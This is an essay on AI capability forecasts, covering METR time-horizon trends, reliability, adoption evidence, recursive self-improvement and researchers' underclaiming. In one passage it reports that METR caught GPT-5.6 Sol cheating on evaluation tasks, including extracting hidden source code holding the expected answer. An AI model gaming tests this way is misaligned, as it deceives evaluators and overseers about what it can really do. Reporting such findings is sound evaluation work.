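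The early forecasts also failed for reasons that may no longer apply. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. Nobody in 1961 had a program that could hold a conversation or help to prove a new theorem. So anyone who cites Simon against Hassabis has to say which of Simon's mistakes Hassabis is repeating. One candidate is his expectation that researchers will solve all the unsolved problems within about three years, although he lists learning from new experience among them.

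## How do sceptics answer forecasts drawn from current trends?

Today's forecasters can extend measured trends, which Simon and Minsky did not have. The best known trend comes from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Since 2025 METR has estimated the "time horizon" of leading models, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, so anyone can extend the curve to predict when machines will do work that takes a person a month or a year. Sceptics doubt that the curve is as precise as it looks and that it measures the kind of work most people do.

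### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to do its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow worker does not distort much, as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, researchers estimate the length instead. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

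chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR reports *h* as the model's 50% time horizon. For example, if *h* is 320 minutes and β is 0.6, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 32-minute task and a 40% chance of completing a 640-minute one.

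A horizon of 320 minutes describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it works alone. It usually finishes much faster than a person would. The model also doesn't have an even chance at every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

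### Three forecasts from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, at 320 minutes. It also found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. To extend a trend, we double the 320 minutes once for each doubling time that passes.

| Trend since | Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
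|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19.4 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 36.8 hours | 254 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 91.5 hours | 1,571 hours | February 2027 |

All three forecasts start from the same model and use the same formula, differing only in how far back their data goes, yet after two years the highest is 22 times the lowest. Forecasters have reason to use only recent data, because companies began training models to reason at length in 2024 and older data may describe a method they have since abandoned. They also have reason to look further back, because a two-year trend depends on only a few models, and a short burst of progress can look like a permanent change.

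The choice of tasks also affects the forecast, even when the models stay the same. METR had just enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, which lowered the estimated time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. On the old test, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Those figures predict a horizon of about 49 hours after one year, instead of 91.5.

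Later measurements do not settle which trend was right. For February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, the three trends predicted a horizon of between 7 and 9.5 hours. A statistical review that METR (2026) published in March estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, longer than any of the trends predicted, even after METR had fixed a mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%. But when the reviewer left out the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, about what the slowest trend predicted. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. The reviewer thought the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

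The next large measurement was even harder to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
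|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

By that date the trends predicted about 11, 17 and 28 hours. Sol's measured result was exactly on the slowest trend if cheating counted as failure, but above the fastest if cheating was left out. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmarks to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

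The year-long period ended in November 2026. Since May, however, METR has warned that its current test is unreliable above 16 hours. All three forecasts in the table exceed that, so the test cannot show whether 19 hours or 91.5 hours was right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had leaned towards the high end. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he cited Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought it not unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of 2026.

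METR's best defence is that these errors matter less than they seem to when the trend is exponential. If its estimate for every model were double the true figure, machines would reach month-long tasks one doubling time later, a delay of three to seven months. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The author still stands by the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months, at which machines would reach month-long tasks in 2030.

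That reply works for the level of the curve but not for its shape. A true AGI should be able to do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Some forecasters therefore expect growth to become faster than exponential before AGI arrives. The note describes one well-known model, from the AI Futures Project, in which a single setting controls how quickly the doublings speed up. Changing that setting moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to show which value is right.

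### How much do the longest tasks weigh?

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the other 26. The March review found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily take three. These errors do not cancel out among the tasks listed as longest, because a disproportionate share of them are tasks whose length METR overestimated. The reviewer's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though the reviewer warned against relying on it.

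The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve flattens to allow for this. When the reviewer changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

Critics also object to METR's choice of human testers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". METR concedes in its note that top engineers would have been faster and that timing people differently could change the horizons by more than a quarter. If the testers were equally slow at everything, this would again delay the forecast without changing the slope. Overestimating the time people need only for long tasks would be a more serious error. The newest models, the only ones that can do those tasks, would then look too good compared with older ones, and some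 of the acceleration since 2024 would be an illusion. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, has raised this possibility.

### Is half the time good enough?

A model with a 50% horizon of five hours fails about half the time at tasks that long. Critics including Marcus point out that we would not call an employee with that record reliable. METR agrees in its note that a 50% horizon does not show which tasks people can safely delegate. Some work is only worth automating if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are costly or hard to spot.

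The table below uses METR's own formula to show how much difference this makes, assuming a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and a β of 0.6. That β is realistic, because Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over one hour at 80%.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 32 minutes |
| 90% | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The last row is not a measurement. According to the note, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each length band to estimate a 99% horizon. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, since a perfect model would score only 98% on a test in which 2% of the tasks were broken. Still, the table shows how a model can complete a task that takes an expert five hours in a demonstration, yet annoy its users with frequent small mistakes.

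Karpathy made a similar point in his conversation with Patel. He called progress in self-driving cars a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He said each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and he thought his team had got through two or three nines in around five years at Tesla.

The formula gives the same result. Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the odds of success by about ten. With a β of 0.6, adding a nine on a task of fixed length requires a model's 50% horizon to grow about 46-fold, or about five and a half doublings. That takes about 16 months if horizons double every 89 days, and about three years if they double every 196 days. This assumes that β stays constant as models improve. The March review offers some support for that assumption, because a curve with one fixed β for all models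 predicted unseen results best.

So Karpathy's objection is a reason to push the forecast back, but it does not refute it. METR replies that time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher rates. If that is right, sceptics and forecasters can agree on the trend and disagree only about how reliable a system must be for a given job. A success rate of 90% may be enough for a programmer who can run a test after every change, or a mathematician with a proof assistant, but a self-driving car needs a much higher one because nobody can undo a crash.

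### Tidy tests and untidy work

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that a program can mark them, but most jobs are not like that. An experienced employee relies on past conversations and on knowing why the last attempt failed, and often has to find out what the customer wants. METR says its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new recruit or freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone familiar with the project could do. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than only by an automatic test.

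Test results are also likely to overstate AI's abilities because companies can train on similar tasks when a program can mark them. METR points out in its note that a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training exercises to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, and that this is hard for a small non-profit to achieve.

Time horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and software, all doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One estimate put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For such reasons, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) argued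 that METR's trend gave little indication of when AI could replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

Forecasters can answer that such a gap only adds another delay. If real work is 16 times as hard for a model as METR's tasks, four more doublings will close the gap, which would take one to two years. This is true only if performance on real work is improving at a similar rate, and the futurist Ramez Naam found some evidence that it isn't in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He examined figures that OpenAI published on how often its models finished the company's own research tasks without human help. From January to July 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and the July result was much the same as the average for the whole period. He calculated from benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks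 of about four hours.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, as Naam partly acknowledges, because OpenAI's research tasks differ from METR's. People also tend to give a better assistant harder work. If OpenAI's researchers did this, the models could have improved a great deal while their success rate at tasks of a given length stayed the same. Still, if the horizon is doubling every few months, the improvement should eventually be noticeable in daily work, and these are among the few published figures from inside a company.

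### "AI as Normal Technology"

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, gives the most complete version of the argument from real work. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and institutions adapted to them.

Sceptics distinguish three stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train language models. Companies then use it to build applications, such as a tool that drafts medical notes. Finally, people and organisations adopt these applications and change the way they work. METR's curve describes the first stage, and the later stages may not keep pace. A hospital has to test a new tool, retrain its staff, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for the tool's mistakes, and a more capable model does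 not speed up most of this.

The sceptics' main historical example is electricity, which had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The benefits came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

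One possible reply is that AI differs from electricity because it can help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can read a company's manuals and write the software that connects it to the company's systems. This may well shorten the delay in offices. It helps less where the delay comes from law, public distrust, or the need to track a drug's effects on patients over five years.

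The essay, like Brooks's warning about slow adoption, is a much better answer to forecasts of economic change than to forecasts of capability, because a machine could be able to do most intellectual tasks before most companies had learned to use it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. That definition doesn't require adoption either, but it would be hard to know whether a system met it until people had tried the system in real jobs.

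### Evidence from productivity and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are adopting AI slowly. They cited a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The number of users can therefore rise quickly while the amount of work that changes stays small.

Sceptics' most cited experiment is a trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints their summary. The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The programmers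 took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, meaning it could complete tasks that take a newcomer an hour about half the time. It still slowed down people who knew their code well, which strongly supports the objection about tidy tasks. But the trial was small, and it tested tools that are now more than a year and a half old and predate the improvement that led Karpathy to stop writing most of his own code. The finding that people misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, even after experiencing it, has lasted better.

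Figures from AI companies call for caution. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its programming agent, and shows the amount of code per person rising eightfold by 2026. The change is too large to be an illusion, but more code is not the same as more progress. A machine can write ten lines where a good programmer would have written two, and somebody still has to decide what is worth building.

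AI's effects on the wider economy were still modest in mid-2026. The economist Noah Smith thinks that AGI, "or whatever you want to call it", has already arrived. Yet in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* he writes that employment is largely undisturbed, productivity growth is decent but unremarkable, and slightly more people drive long-distance lorries than a decade ago. Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some executives now want to hire more people because of AI's costs and limitations.

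Marcus takes this as evidence that AI is less capable than companies claim, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it even if AI were very capable. We cannot tell from employment figures which of them is right, but the figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026 and against the assumption that impressive models change the economy as soon as they appear.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

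AI research could escape most of these delays, because AI companies can use their newest models on their own research at once, without waiting for customers or regulators. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that companies often do this before releasing a model to the public. If better models speed up research, and the research produces better models, progress could outpace any trend drawn from the past. Good described this possibility in 1965 and called its result an "intelligence explosion". Many people now call the process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how strong the effect must be to qualify.

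Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the self-improvement loop must be to sustain itself. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. Percentage growth speeds up only if the elasticity of further improvement is above 1. For example, if algorithms become twice as efficient and the elasticity is 0.5, researchers' output of improvements rises by 41%. That is less than double, so percentage growth slows. If the elasticity is 1.3, their output rises by 146% and percentage growth speeds up.

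This total is the sum of two effects. The first is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in most industries because the easy ideas are found first. The second is the effect of better AI on research, which depends on how much algorithmic advances improve the models and how much those models then improve the research. An acceleration sustains itself only if the total stays above 1 without any growth in computing power or staff. Even a fully automated laboratory could fail to sustain one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

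Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that for AI research to enter a self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make it at least 15% more productive. Since programming agents arrived, the gain has been around 9% per point. By this estimate, the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the effect has been growing. In a separate note from METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

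Naam reaches the same conclusion about the present but thinks the threshold is much further away. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times on Cunningham's figures. The gap suggests how uncertain both calculations are. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's further argument, made in September 2026 from public data, that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating.

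Better evidence against him came two months later. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records, including the scores of unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

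The result surprised some forecasters who already expected fast progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi also grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen no general change in the rate of progress. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

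Sceptics can still object to the finding on several grounds, most of which METR raised itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they worked up to 12 times as fast as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual staff can speed up more than the company as a whole, which was progressing at about twice its old rate.

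Outsiders also cannot easily check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. By his account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but thought development could speed up further. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in appearing ahead. METR does not accept payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access to their models.

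The report and the economists' model conflict less than the reactions suggest. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up while its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if computing power stopped growing, and nobody has tested whether this one would. Naam was probably wrong to deny that progress had sped up, but he may still be right that the acceleration cannot sustain itself.

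Whether AI can speed up its own development depends on what limits that development. An automated researcher still needs computers to run experiments on, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have argued that each unit of AI progress has been costing more than the one before. Progress might also accelerate only in work that a program can check, such as making code run faster, and then stall on the parts of research that need judgement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to another limit, the time needed to train and test each new model. If this always takes months, capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially, but they cannot become infinite by a particular date.

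Patel thinks these obstacles will matter less than sceptics expect. He compares AI research with mathematics because both reward persistence and the quick use of known techniques. In mathematics, models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems within a few years. The comparison is plausible for small improvements to an algorithm but weaker for deciding which large experiment to run. A mathematician can check a proof in hours or days, while a company may spend months and a lot of money finding out that an idea doesn't work at full scale. METR reported seeing no evidence of major obstacles to continued progress over the next 12 months, but added that it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times during the study.

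CSET warns that new data may not resolve the dispute, because people with different assumptions about how research works will interpret the same figures differently. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful and have listed the numbers they would like companies to publish, including how quickly algorithms are improving, how research spending is split among staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

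## Do norms of humility lead clever people to understate machine intelligence?

When the same figures support more than one conclusion, as the figures on AI's self-improvement do, an expert's habits can influence which conclusion they reach. Some people who think machines are already intelligent suspect that critics understate what AI can do for social or emotional reasons. They offer three main explanations:

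- Professional caution: hype has embarrassed AI researchers so often that their colleagues now reward understatement.
- Modesty: able people learn to play down their own cleverness, or the importance of cleverness, and carry the habit over to machines.
- Pride: people who value their own thinking most are the least willing to admit that a machine can think.

These explanations make different predictions.

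| | Professional caution | Modesty | Pride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who understates most? | Researchers whose colleagues punish hype | People who underrate themselves | People who prize their own intelligence |
| On which tasks? | Those that have embarrassed the field before | Those they find easy themselves | Those they are proud of |
| Would anonymity help? | Yes, a great deal | Only a little, if the habit has become a belief | Only a little |

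Modesty predicts that people who rate themselves low will also rate machines low. Pride predicts roughly the opposite.

### From wishful names to a professional norm

AI researchers have been warning each other about exaggeration for at least 50 years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer might call a procedure UNDERSTAND and then feel, whenever he read the code, that the program understood something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that the programmer instead give the procedure a meaningless label, such as G0034, and then try to convince someone that it understood anything.

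This was one of three bad habits he ridiculed. In a short appreciation also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Jocelyn Ireson-Paine particularly enjoyed his description of a researcher who finds the faults in the first version of a program and behaves as if he had already written the second.

McDermott worried about AI's reputation and wrote that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". He said researchers were defensive when outsiders called them cranks, but privately proud of exploring weird ideas. If so, their published claims were not a reliable guide to what they believed. His own paper was deliberately one-sided. At the end he acknowledged that most AI researchers were responsible people who did good work, then joked that saying anything good about anyone was beyond the paper's scope.

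Later critics applied his point to benchmarks and language models. Mitchell objected to naming benchmarks after broad abilities such as reading comprehension, because a machine that beats people on such a test may still read much worse than they do. Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned against using "knows", "believes" and "thinks" loosely about language models, and urged people to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still cites McDermott, and recommends describing a system only by its proven capabilities.

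This is good advice, but cautious words can mislead too. If a program has worked out a new answer, saying it "retrieved" the answer is as inaccurate as saying a program "understood" a question when it only matched keywords.

The norm also influences researchers' vocabulary less than its supporters would like. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. If professional caution leads researchers to understate what machines can do, it is more likely to affect how they report results than which words they use.

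In his 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger gives a historical reason for such caution. He thinks that by 2012, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. They concentrated on narrower tasks, such as driving, and in his view were too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction. Krueger was explaining attitudes to AI's dangers rather than its abilities, and he relied on his own ten years in the field, not on a survey.

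### Bowman's four kinds of underclaiming

Samuel Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers who work on language had overcorrected. He used "underclaiming" for statements that make the best systems sound much less capable than they are, and he gave four kinds of example:

- Researchers cite an old model's failure as if current models shared it.
- They publish new studies of old models when much better ones are available.
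- They treat a philosophical argument about meaning as evidence of poor performance.
- They report scores on questions chosen to defeat a model as if the questions were typical.

His best example of the first kind involves SQuAD, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers questions about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted distracting sentences into the passages. These sharply lowered the scores of the best models of the time but did not fool people. Bowman compared those results with the scores of models released over the next two years. A score of 100 means that every answer matched the correct one.

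| Model | Year | Original test | Milder distraction | Stronger distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 on the stronger version and from 50 to 23 on the milder one. Yet in an award-winning paper of 2020, Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang's result in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems", and other researchers did much the same. XLNet still lost 20 points to distractions that people could ignore, so the problem had not gone away. In 2020 a careful writer could have said that models were easily distracted, but not that they were as easily distracted as in 2017.

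For the second kind, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing language models. None looked at a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The choice of model could greatly affect the results. On a test that requires common sense to work out what pronouns refer to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right. Researchers could generally have run their analyses on newer models of this type without changing their methods.

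The third kind often involved Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of meaning, but points out that it can't be used to predict how well a model will translate or answer questions. Other researchers cited it as though it could. Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz used it to justify a new training technique, although their technique also trains models only on text.

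The fourth kind comes from a popular way of making hard tests. Researchers pay people to write questions, and build the test from those that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. Because people disagree about the right answers to some questions, a careful person could also score zero on a test built this way. Bowman concludes that an absolute score on such a test is meaningless as a measure of ability.

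He thinks underclaiming does practical harm. Suppose an employer uses a program to sort job applications and can see that it saves time. If researchers tell the employer that such programs understand nothing, the employer will probably stop listening, and may then ignore an accurate warning that the program discriminates against women. Underclaiming also wastes research on problems that newer systems have already solved. And underclaiming makes it harder to persuade governments to prepare for more powerful systems, because people who have heard that the technology doesn't work see no reason to hurry.

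Bowman suggests several motives for underclaiming. Some researchers are reacting against hype, and others may hope to discourage companies from using harmful systems. Distrust can also be reasonable, because disappointment had often followed impressive test scores. When he describes negative claims as "cloaked in a frame of individual or field-level modesty", he means modesty about results. Nothing in his examples suggests that the researchers were playing down their own cleverness. He also chose the examples to illustrate a problem, so they do not show whether underclaiming is more common than overclaiming.

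### Has underclaiming continued?

Researchers have continued to test old models on a large scale. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers, published between 2022 and early 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

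The true gap may be smaller, because most papers do not give the date of their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the tests took place six months before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the assumption exaggerates the lag, or researchers who report their dates also tend to use better models.

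They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than the models tested, and this was becoming more common. So a reader who sees "AI fails at diagnosis" in an abstract may be reading about a cheap, outdated model. But generalizing can also overstate what AI can do, as when researchers find that one model passes an exam and conclude that "AI" can.

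If researchers chose weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor wrote down this prediction before analysing the data, and the data did not confirm it. They do not know why researchers chose the models they did, but suggest publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons.

Delay only partly explains why medical studies test old models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in a study rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to 18 months by mid-2026. Randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence about treatments and tools, used particularly old models. Trials take a long time, but 62% tested a model family that its developer had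 stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Among studies of model families still being updated, trials used models no older than those in other studies, though there were only 22 such trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the main cause is researchers' choice of models, which researchers could change.

A study of an old model can still be right. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. It also notes that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about what it tested, and that a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if its developers leave out how they ran it. Independent research is slower than company reports, but it provides an outside check. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*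 (2026), the law professor Julia Powles says that without peer-reviewed studies, the only checks on AI development are inside the companies.

This sort of underclaiming therefore persisted into 2026, but convenience, cost and habit could produce most of it without any norm of humility. Bowman's proposed remedy, which works whatever the cause, is for anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

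### Does modesty about oneself extend to machines?

The modesty hypothesis is more personal. It requires a chain of steps:

1. Able people learn that boasting about their intelligence makes others dislike them, and that praising intelligence in general can sound like boasting.
2. They come to believe what they first said out of politeness, that their abilities are ordinary or that ability matters less than effort and kindness.
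3. They conclude that the things they do well cannot be very difficult.
4. When a machine does the same things, they are not impressed.

A mathematician might sincerely say that her proofs need only patience and a few familiar tricks. If a machine then produces a similar proof, she may just as sincerely say the same about its proof.

Each step in this argument is plausible, but any of them could be wrong. Someone might be modest in conversation and still be accurate in a journal. Modesty could also have the opposite effect, because a person who thinks her own reasoning is nothing special has one less reason to deny that a machine can do it.

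People in communities that prize intelligence often warn each other not to overrate it. They accept that IQ tests predict many kinds of achievement, but think drive, kindness, common sense and a willingness to question one's own ideas deserve more attention. This norm is sensible for choosing colleagues, and would lead to a mistake about machines only if someone inferred from it that a machine with great intellectual ability must be unimportant.

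The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2012), argued that people avoid calling others unintelligent, even in private, because it sounds cruel. Psychologists call this social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds best. His evidence was a large American election survey in 2000, in which interviewers rated each person's apparent intelligence from "very low" to "very high". Intelligence test scores form a bell curve, with most people near the middle, but the interviewers' ratings did not.

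Caplan's readers offered other explanations. One suggested that interviewers were comparing adults with children or dogs instead of with the average adult. Another noted that educated people were overrepresented in the survey. A third thought the interviewers might underestimate the average person, which would make almost everyone they met seem clever.

Even if Caplan is right about the ratings, they concern politeness to people, and nobody has to be polite to a machine. But the bias he describes could still lead people to underrate machines, even if they aren't modest about themselves. If we exaggerate how well ordinary people reason, we set the standard for "human-level" too high.

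Many people who play down intelligence point out that the cleverest people rarely run the world, and that charm, money and connections often matter more for gaining power. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts this but argues that it concerns the wrong kind of intelligence. The book uses the word to mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates "nerds from jocks". Charm also comes from the brain, as does the ability to aim a rifle or move a crowd to tears, and mice have none of these abilities.

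That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine with every human mental ability would still be harmless or unimportant, but it does not show that any existing machine has all those abilities. Today's systems are much better at mathematics than at handling ordinary objects, so a sceptic can still say that they have mostly acquired academic abilities.

### Do able people underrate themselves?

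The modesty hypothesis has some apparent support from psychology. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning published a set of experiments with Cornell University students. In one, 45 students took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated how their scores compared with other students'. Those in the lowest quarter had done better than only 12% of their peers on average, but thought they had beaten 62%. The study is famous for this overconfidence, but the students in the top quarter underestimated themselves. They had done better than 86% of their peers on average and guessed 68%.

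Kruger and Dunning thought the top students had a fair idea of how well they had done but underestimated their rank because they assumed others had done well too, not out of modesty. In a similar experiment on grammar, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank after seeing other people's answers. This suggests a simpler explanation than humility for underrating machines. An expert who forgets how hard a task is for most people will be less impressed when a machine does it.

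Critics argue that much of the pattern is a statistical effect. If students had no idea how they did and all guessed that they beat 66% of the others, the pattern would appear even if none of them were unusually vain or modest. Those in the bottom quarter, who beat 12.5% on average, would overestimate themselves by 53.5 points, and those in the top quarter, who beat 87.5%, would underestimate themselves by 21.5 points. People at the top also have little room to guess too high, and some of them are there partly because they were lucky on the day.

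In 2020 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski used methods designed to avoid this problem on data from 929 people. They found that self-rated intelligence rose with measured intelligence in roughly a straight line, and that the self-ratings of less able people were no more erratic than those of others. Their result does not rule out that some very able people underrate themselves. But Kruger and Dunning's graph cannot establish that able people are modest, let alone that modesty leads them to understate machine intelligence.

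### Turing's explanation from pride

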